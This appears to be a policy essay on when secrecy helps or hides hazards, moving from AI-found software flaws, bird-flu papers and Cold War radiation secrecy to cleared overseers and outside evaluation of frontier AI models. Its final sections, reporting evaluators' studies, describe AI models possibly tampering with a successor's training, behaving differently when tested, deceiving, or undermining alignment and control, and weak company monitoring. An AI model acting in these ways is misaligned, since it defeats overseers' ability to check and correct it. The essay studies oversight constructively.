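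The broadest evidence comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten years of public records. The number of published flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Yet companies took about as long as before to fix flaws reported to one large disclosure programme, with a median of 96 to 119 days every year since 2016. Attackers weren't noticeably faster either. Lbath and colleagues could not tell whether defenders had kept up with many more flaws or attackers had not yet made much use of AI.

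They did find that reports fared better when the finder chose them carefully or the owner of the code did the searching. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system, sends relatively few reports, and 82 of its 87 had led to fixes. Maintainers had fixed 25 per cent of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had checked, and 5 per cent of those that Anthropic had sent directly. The two groups of reports differ in age and severity, so the checking explains only part of the gap. A private report protects nobody if the maintainer has no time to read it, and it creates another copy of the secret that someone could steal.

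### How long the head start lasted

The argument for restricting Mythos Preview depends on attackers not getting an equivalent model soon. About four months after partners got access, a Chinese developer released the weights of GLM 5.3. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. On this test, the head start was therefore about four months, close to the point when secrecy stops being worthwhile in the illustration's 50 per cent case.

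Cheaper models can find many of the same flaws when told where to look. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that their company's AI system had discovered, giving the models the right files to examine. The best model found 65 of them, but it did worse on code in C, the language of much basic infrastructure. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), the best of three other models found three of six flaws linked to Mythos.

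These tests probably overstate how quickly an attacker would find a particular secret, because an attacker has to choose among millions of files. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger is more direct evidence. It rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings sat unreported, the more likely others were to find and fix them first. If most of the duplicates arose that way, rediscovery is already far more common than RAND found. But the count doesn't separate flaws that others fixed first from flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

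Anthropic has widened access in stages. It added about 150 organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and in October opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify. Restricting the model at first seems to have been right, because large software companies fixed many flaws in those months. The restriction helped volunteers less, because they needed money and reviewers more than another list of flaws.

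### The bird flu papers

An automatic update can fix a software flaw, but biology has no equivalent. By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that altered H5N1 viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

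In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The researchers paused their experiments in January 2012. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The American board looked at revised versions in March and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. Members also heard that the details could help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had found no workable way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a member who disagreed, complained that the meeting's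 organisers had chosen speakers who would produce this result.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the board had come to think that fewer people could misuse the papers and that more defenders could use them. The second claim was weaker, because the findings would help defenders only if laboratories analysed samples quickly and governments then acted on a warning. Nobody has publicly linked the papers to an attack, but attacks with engineered viruses are so rare that this would probably be true even if publishing had been a mistake.

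By the time the board reversed its position, secrecy was already difficult because many scientists knew the results and the dispute had drawn attention to the papers. US policy has since focused on deciding which experiments to fund, before they produce results that might need to be kept secret. The government paused funding for some work of this kind from 2014 to 2017 and issued a stricter review policy in 2024.

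In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in countries such as China. Such research makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread. The order suspended funding for it elsewhere until the White House science office replaced the 2024 policy, but the office missed its 120-day deadline. The order also calls for a public list of the research covered by the new rules, with exceptions for national security. These rules govern research funding far more than publication, so a privately funded laboratory with a dangerous result is much freer to decide whether to publish it.

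### Can novices use what they learn?

Even a full scientific paper may be of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models change that. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other half access to the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

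Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (69 per cent against 55), though this difference could be due to chance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

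The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

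Novices may be the wrong people to worry about, too. Many probably fall below the Goldilocks zone because they couldn't tell when a model's answer was wrong. A biology graduate who already knows how to grow cells might gain much more from the same answer. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Evidence that would decide it

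For software, researchers still need to know how often attackers find a flaw that someone else is keeping secret. Anthropic's ledger already records the date of each of its 7,349 entries. If the company also published when someone else found each duplicate, researchers could calculate a rate of rediscovery for the AI era. Security firms that keep old network traffic could then search it for attacks that used the same flaws before anyone disclosed them. A rate near RAND's 6 per cent would support the usual 90 days of secrecy, while a rate near 50 per cent would mean cutting that period to days, at least where maintainers can patch flaws that fast.

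An AI developer could test whether early access to a model helps defenders. When more qualified organisations apply than it can accept at once, it could choose at random which ones go first. Six months later, an outside body would compare how many serious flaws remained in each group's own software and how many break-ins each group had suffered. If the organisations that waited did just as well, restricting access would have achieved little. If they did much worse, the head start would be worth having, and the developer should let more defenders in sooner.

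In biology, researchers could repeat the trial with current models and include people with some laboratory training. They would need many more participants, since reliably detecting a rise in success from 5 to 10 per cent takes over 400 people in each group. For papers like Fouchier's, a review board could ask flu laboratories and vaccine makers before publication what they would do with the details, and check three years later whether they had done it. If none had, a version without the details would have served defenders just as well. There is no comparable check for attackers, because a single attack could be a catastrophe and years without one prove little. Review boards will still have to use their judgment about how much the details would help attackers.

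## Does secrecy hide hazards from those who could correct them?

A software company that hears privately about a flaw in its product usually wants to fix it, but an agency that has endangered people also has reasons to hide the danger, because admitting it can bring lawsuits, bad headlines and the end of a programme the agency believes in. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over nuclear weapons work from the army in January 1947, is a good test of whether officials use secrecy for such reasons, because investigators later read its staff's internal correspondence.

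### The 1947 memorandum

On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr. of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the commission should release no document that mentioned experiments on people and might "have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Staff were to classify such documents as Secret. The Deseret News article *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* printed the text in 1994.

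By the end of 1946, doctors working for the bomb project had injected 17 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, traces what happened to a report on two of them. In December 1946, a senior army doctor recommended releasing the report because the existing rules allowed it. Two months later, a declassification officer at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) refused, warning of a "devastating lawsuit". The heads of biology and health at Argonne National Laboratory thought publication would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still withheld the report on the grounds that the injections had not been meant as treatment. A fuller report from 1950 was not available to the public until 1971.

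The AEC based widespread plutonium safety procedures on the 1950 report, which gave workers some protection. The secrecy mainly hurt the patients and their families, who could not demand medical care or sue over an experiment they knew nothing about.

In September 1947 the AEC's acting medical adviser, Albert Holland, proposed classifying as Confidential all documents about "known medical or public health hazards". ACHRE found that public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. The insurance branch noted that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though it could not say that publishing the paper would do the AEC unjustified harm.

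ACHRE allowed that these officials may have sincerely believed that bad publicity would weaken the weapons programme and therefore national security. But that reasoning would let an agency classify any of its own mistakes, and the AEC was then telling the public that it kept secrets only for national security.

### What the 1995 committee found

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* identified nearly 4,000 experiments the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer and probably did no physical harm. After about 1950, officials very rarely classified the existence of an experiment on people. But they withheld information in other ways, such as telling researchers that a finding was unclassified but should not reach the press.

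The government hid its deliberate releases of radiation into the environment much more thoroughly. It carried out several hundred, mostly to test weapons and equipment or to see how radiation spread, and kept them secret from the people living nearby. In late 1993, government auditors could list only thirteen. Where researchers could reconstruct the doses, the releases alone are unlikely to have injured the public. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes ACHRE's view that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and dishonesty that followed. Witnesses told the committee that the government had kept secrets from Americans rather than from the enemy, a complaint that also fits Venona.

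The uranium miners are an exception to that view, and an important one because at least several hundred of them died of lung cancer. Government researchers studied the men while they worked and knew that the radon in the mines far exceeded levels known to be dangerous. The government neither made the mines install ventilation nor adequately warned the miners. Public Health Service doctors had agreed not to alarm the miners in return for access to the mines, and formal classification played little part. Declassifying documents would not have saved these men unless someone had also told them about the radon or forced the owners to clear it.

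Old secrets also proved hard to uncover. ACHRE found that agencies with good reasons for secrecy had often failed to keep records that would let exposed people learn later what had happened to them. The committee could not answer some of its questions because the files had disappeared.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The test, called Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 and dropped radioactive coral dust on inhabited islands to the east. The US task force took two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap and Utirik, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

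Officials had reasons to doubt that Bikini was a suitable test site. After the first atomic test in 1945, the Manhattan Project's head of radiological safety advised against another test of similar size within 150 miles of people. Rongelap is about 110 miles from Bikini. By April 1948 the military had also concluded that most of the Marshall Islands did not meet its weather criteria for a test site (Makhijani 2025, *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands*).

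The AEC's statements about the islanders became harder to defend as March went on. On 5 March its information director, Morse Salisbury, circulated a *Draft AEC-DOD Statement* (1954), which said that some people from Rongelap had suffered headaches and nausea that had since eased. The official release on 11 March left out these symptoms and said, "There were no burns. All were reported well." An air force unit passed the text on in a *Press Release* (1954) memorandum and ordered personnel to make nothing further public. The statement about burns may have been true that day, because radiation burns often take about two weeks to appear.

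By the end of March 1954, many of the Rongelap people had burns and were losing their hair. On 31 March the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who had just visited them, said in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954) that none of the 28 exposed American weather staff had burns. He said only that the 236 islanders "appeared to me to be well and happy". In April the task force calculated that people on Rongelap had received 100 to 130 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure), when the limit for AEC workers was 3.9. The AEC acknowledged 74 cases of burns in its report on the first half of 1954, so it hid the injuries from the public for months rather than decades.

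The AEC could not control what happened in Japan. The fishing boat *Fukuryu Maru* came home on 14 March with 23 irradiated men aboard. Strauss said the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, but a State Department telegram had already placed it 14 miles outside. For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the men's doctors what the radioactive ash contained. This secret had a better justification than the others, since the ash's mix of elements could help a rival work out how the bomb was built. But Japanese scientists analysed the ash themselves and published the results. One crewman died in September of a liver disease that the radiation may have made worse. The American data probably would not have saved him, because doctors had little treatment to offer.

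Americans waited nearly a year for the most useful information. In February 1955 the AEC reported in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. It added that sheltering in an ordinary basement would cut the radiation to about a tenth, and that people should wash and avoid contaminated food. Parts of the report had been classified until then, although the physicist Ralph Lapp had already published his own warnings. No attack came, so no Americans died because of the delay. But the same advice, given before the test, could have reduced people's exposure on Rongelap. In April 1954 the Marshallese asked the United Nations for safety instruction if the tests could not be stopped.

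Publicity was still a concern in 1958, when Salisbury passed on advice to delay a book about the islanders' injuries until about August because it might turn world opinion against that year's tests. Strauss's explanation of the accident, that the wind had shifted unexpectedly, went largely uncorrected for much longer. A 2013 Defense Department study attributed the accident mostly to the explosion itself, which had dumped its debris close by. Strauss may have been honestly mistaken, but outsiders could not correct him without the data.

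### The Reynolds accident report

The legal rule that lets the US government withhold state secrets from a court began with an accident. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The government first argued that the report should stay private so that military investigators could criticise their own service freely. The air force claimed that disclosure would harm national security and the development of secret equipment only after the judge rejected this argument. It refused to show the report even to the judge, who ruled for the widows and awarded them $225,000. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three without reading the report. The widows settled for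 $170,000.

The air force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it through a website in 2000. The report mentioned the secret equipment but did not explain how it worked. It said the aircraft was unsafe to fly because nobody had installed heat shields that the air force's own technical orders required. Nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape, either.

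The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005. It thought the air force's statements could reasonably mean that the report would reveal facts about the B-29 itself, not only about the equipment. That defeated the fraud charge, which is very hard to prove, but it did not establish that the report had been dangerous. The Soviet Union was already flying its own copy of the B-29 by 1950, so it would probably have learned little from reading about a missing heat shield.

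The people who could repair the fault knew about it, since the air force had already ordered the shields. But for about half a century, the secrecy hid the air force's failure to follow its own orders from the people with the strongest reason to expose it.

### How much is over-classified

These cases would matter less if unnecessary secrets were rare. Estimates of the share of secrets that are unnecessary range from 5 to 90 per cent, and the table also includes a Pentagon official's guess and the results of an audit.

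| Who made the estimate | Share needlessly secret | What they were judging |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who ran the system, 1990s | 5–10% | Their own system |
| Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, 2004 | Perhaps 50% | Classified information in general |
| Thomas Kean, 9/11 Commission chairman, 2004 | 75% | Intelligence about the 9/11 attacks |
| Rodney McDaniel, Reagan's National Security Council | 90% | Classified information in general |
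| Defense Science Board, 1970 | Perhaps 90% | Technical information |
| Information Security Oversight Office, 2006 | 24%, plus 12% doubtful | Old records that agencies had pulled from public shelves |

The people giving these figures often had a stake in the answer, and they were measuring different things. Suppose one paragraph of a twenty-paragraph report contains a real secret. Someone counting documents would call the report correctly classified, but someone counting paragraphs would call 95 per cent of it needlessly secret. A document can also deserve protection when an official writes it but no longer deserve it when a historian reads it thirty years later.

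The 2006 figure is the most trustworthy in one respect, because auditors checked a sample of actual records against the rules. But those records were unusual because the public had already had access to them. Blanton adds that by 2016 the interagency appeals panel had overruled agencies more than 70 per cent of the time, though the documents people appeal about are not typical either.

Even a careful audit might not find a stable rate. Blanton describes an experienced reviewer who blacked out the middle of a White House email and, about a week later, blacked out the top and bottom of another copy but left the middle. The reviewer explained that different stories had been in the news each time. If the same reviewer can make opposite decisions, the true rate depends partly on who checks and when.

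Even so, over-classification is probably common. Haave gave her figure to a House subcommittee, and William Leonard, then head of the Information Security Oversight Office, said at the same hearing that his own estimate would be even higher.

These percentages don't measure how many hazards officials have hidden. A single withheld report on fallout can matter much more than millions of needlessly secret memos about meetings, which may hurt nobody.

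### Reports that pilots file in confidence

The strongest evidence against more publicity comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

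The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over as the recipient. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes an unsafe event and gives a name and telephone number.
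2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call for more details.
3. They remove everything that identifies the person and send back the part of the form with the name on it, stamped with the date as proof of filing.
4. NASA alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards and adds many of the anonymised reports to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the penalty for someone who filed within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA was receiving about 100,000 reports a year by the late 2010s and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

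Danish air traffic controllers feared punishment and exposure in the press, so in 2001 parliament gave them immunity for most honest mistakes and made it an offence to break their confidentiality. They filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also changed what controllers had to report, so confidentiality does not explain the whole increase. More reports don't prove that flying became safer, but such a large increase strongly suggests that fear had kept controllers from reporting hazards.

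Confidential reporting corrects hazards only if someone acts on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that FAA data showed more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners came close to each other there, and voluntary reports described similar encounters going back to 2011. The FAA had these warnings but either missed the pattern or did not act on it.

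NASA itself has confused protecting pilots with protecting airlines. In the early 2000s it interviewed about 24,000 pilots about safety problems, and in 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press. An official said releasing them could damage "public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" the airlines. After an outcry, NASA's administrator disowned that reasoning, and the agency released part of the data on New Year's Eve.

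### Whom the confidentiality protects

Both sides can be right, because confidentiality for a person who reports a hazard tends to bring the hazard to light, whereas secrecy for the body that caused it tends to keep it hidden. People who redesign a landing approach rarely need the name of the pilot who reported a problem, but they do need the details of the approach. The AEC could have removed the patients' names from the plutonium report, but it kept the whole experiment secret instead.

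A single document can contain some information that should stay secret and some that should be released. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court let the air force withhold what witnesses to a crash had said under a promise of confidentiality, but ordered it to release its mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. The same division in the Reynolds case would have protected the frank opinions the air force said it was worried about, while letting the widows learn about the heat shields.

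Several kinds of evidence can show which sort of arrangement an agency or company is running, whether the reports concern aircraft or AI incidents.

| Evidence | Protects the person reporting | Protects the body responsible |
|---|---|---|
| What readers of the published version cannot see | Names and identifying details | The hazard, or the whole report |
| Who receives the reports | Someone without power to punish or a reputation at stake | The body that caused the hazard |
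| Who reviews them before release | Safety analysts | Lawyers, insurers or press officers |
| What the people at risk learn | Enough to protect themselves | Little or nothing |
| What happens after a serious accident | The facts come out | The same secrecy continues |

The written rules may not reveal whether secrecy hides hazards, since the Atomic Energy Commission's public policy sounded reasonable in 1947. A better test would be for an outside investigator to review every serious accident in a field over five years and check whether the responsible body already had a warning, when it received it, and when the people at risk found out. If warnings usually reached those people within weeks, confidentiality would be working as intended. If the body had often known for years and told only its lawyers, it would be using confidentiality to protect itself.

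## Can cleared overseers stand in for the public?

Most democracies let a few trusted people see secrets on behalf of everyone else. They may be legislators on an intelligence committee, judges who approve surveillance or, at AI companies, outside experts bound by a confidentiality agreement. Sagar objects that citizens can't tell whether these people are doing their job. But many old secrets have since come out, so the public can now see how two important American overseers performed.

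### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Few congressional committees have had as much access to a secret programme as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep it "fully and currently informed". It could also send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal described it as perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

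The committee mostly used its power to push for more nuclear technology. In 1949 its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, although most of the AEC's commissioners opposed it. The committee also backed nuclear submarines, which worked, and a nuclear-powered bomber. The bomber program cost about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, and no aircraft has ever flown on nuclear power.

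Some of the Joint Committee's leading members came from states that depended on the nuclear programme, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. The agriculture committees openly favour farmers, so secrecy did not create this kind of bias. But anyone can read the farm budget and argue with those committees, while few people outside the Joint Committee knew enough to argue with it about nuclear weapons.

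The committee did sometimes inform the public. In 1957 it held open hearings on fallout, where dozens of scientists testified and disagreed. It was slower to help the uranium miners, holding hearings on them in 1967, after the *Washington Post* had reported on their deaths from lung cancer.

Giving overseers access also carries a security risk. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. It was an extract from a history that the committee's staff had written to argue that the programme should have moved faster.

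### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may spy on particular people inside the United States. Its judges have life tenure and no stake in the intelligence agencies, so they are much more independent than the Joint Committee was. But they usually hear only the government's side, in secret. Donohue warns that hearing one side alone makes poor decisions more likely.

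Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which lapsed in March 2020 except for existing investigations, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order to obtain business records or other "tangible things". After a 2006 amendment, the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Most readers would have taken this to mean the records of a suspect or the suspect's contacts.

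In May 2006 the court accepted a much broader reading. The government argued that everyone's call records were "relevant" because terrorists' records were among them and the National Security Agency (NSA) could find those only by searching the whole collection. On this basis the NSA gathered the numbers, times and durations of a large share of calls in the United States, but not what people said. Analysts could start with a suspicious number and follow its contacts through three steps. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million numbers.

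Fourteen judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times by the summer of 2013. Yet the court did not write a full opinion explaining the legal theory until that August, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of its orders to the press.

The court did enforce its conditions when it learned the NSA had broken them. In 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been checking incoming records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a central safeguard had "never functioned effectively", and he restricted the searches for several months. But the violations had gone on for almost three years, because the judges depended on the NSA to report them.

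Some members of Congress also knew how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, told the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. He was not allowed to say what the interpretation was. The Constitution would have protected him from prosecution if he had revealed it in a Senate speech, but he would probably have lost his seat on the committee. His warning let people know that a secret interpretation existed, though hardly anyone could do much with that knowledge.

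In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The court called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government had also argued that Congress endorsed its reading by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011. The judges replied that Congress could not have endorsed an interpretation that many of its members and the whole public did not know about.

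It is plausible that the secret judges would have ruled differently if they had heard both sides, but it is not certain, because a judge in New York who heard both sides in 2013 found the programme lawful.

Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015 and told the surveillance court to appoint a panel of at least five outside advocates with clearances. The court must appoint one of them when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge declines. The government must also review the court's significant opinions for release.

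The advocates have made some difference. In 2018 they argued that the FBI was breaking the law by not keeping separate records of its searches for Americans in a surveillance database. The court agreed, a review court upheld that part of the decision, and the government published both opinions in 2019. This suggests that a secret court works better when someone with a clearance has the job of arguing against the government.

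### Secret institutions that use opaque AI

Judge Walton could at least find out what the NSA's list was for and how analysts used it. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the legal scholar and former White House lawyer Ashley Deeks considers what happens when officials can't fully explain their own tools. She describes national security agencies as a black box because the public can't see inside them. An agency that uses AI in secret can add a second black box, because even the developers of many AI systems can't say exactly why they give a particular answer.

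Suppose an AI system ranks 5,000 people by how likely they are to be planning an attack, and an agency puts the top 50 under surveillance. A cleared senator can demand the list and the agency's legal advice, but her clearance does little to help her understand the system itself. She still can't learn why it ranked one person 40th and another 400th, and the analyst who used it may not know either.

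Deeks worries that this will make it harder to ensure that agencies act lawfully and competently, give reasons for their actions and answer for their mistakes. She wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk uses of AI, partly modelled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and tell the intelligence committees. She also wants agencies to check themselves more thoroughly, with lawyers and technical experts involved before a system goes into use.

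Her other substitutes come from outside the usual system of oversight. Her 2020 article *Secrecy Surrogates* had suggested that technology companies, foreign allies, and American states and cities could do some of the public's oversight work. A company that supplies an agency may see how the agency uses its product, and it can object or sue. In 2016, for example, Microsoft sued over court orders that stopped it from telling customers when the government had read their email, and the Justice Department later limited its use of such orders. An ally can refuse to share intelligence until it learns how an AI system will use it.

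These checks are useful mainly because the organisations don't depend on the agency for everything they know. But companies and foreign allies, unlike states and cities, don't answer to American voters. Companies want government contracts, and allies have their own secrets. A company that supplies an AI system may also be the least willing to publicise the system's faults.

### What an AI evaluator can see

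AI companies increasingly ask outsiders to test their models for dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for these tests. It matches the levels to wording in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

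| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information from the company | Wording in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | State of the art | A large jump in capability |
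| AL3 (white-box) | See all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it (0.999^100). An evaluator with grey-box access can read the 0.1 per cent probability directly. If a million users ask the same question, about a thousand will get the dangerous answer.

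White-box access also lets an evaluator retrain a model that refuses to discuss viruses so that it stops refusing. The evaluator can then find out whether the model is able to provide a lot of information about viruses or very little, which can't be determined from the refusals alone.

Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that two leading evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues also admit that wider access has risks, since an evaluator could leak a company's secrets or, after working for several companies, unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. That seems reasonable for protecting documents,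 but a reading room doesn't stop evaluators from using what they learned at one company when they work for another.

Even full access to a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

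### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its February models automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

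The next review shows more clearly what a reader with access can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, was low. METR's team read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

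The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even a careful reader of only the public version would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring. METR could correct that impression without publishing the examples.

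Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says that it made only minor changes to the review after the company commented, and changed none of its conclusions. This speaks well of Anthropic. But a veto is worrying even if the company never seems to use it, because a blocked review would be a deep secret, meaning that the public would not know it existed.

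In November METR published a closer look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask to use those models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly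 two" would have been more informative. The published sentence was accurate, but it sounded more certain and more reassuring than what the company believed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

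The dispute over speed matters in practice because Anthropic has published an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed this threshold, though they agreed that catastrophic risk was low. The threshold is public, but outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic applied it correctly because most of the best evidence is secret.

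### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. The companies then announced quite different arrangements.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
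| Veto over publication | None | None; the assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | No general power announced | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have desks and equipment from Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

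OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a more limited pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not do.

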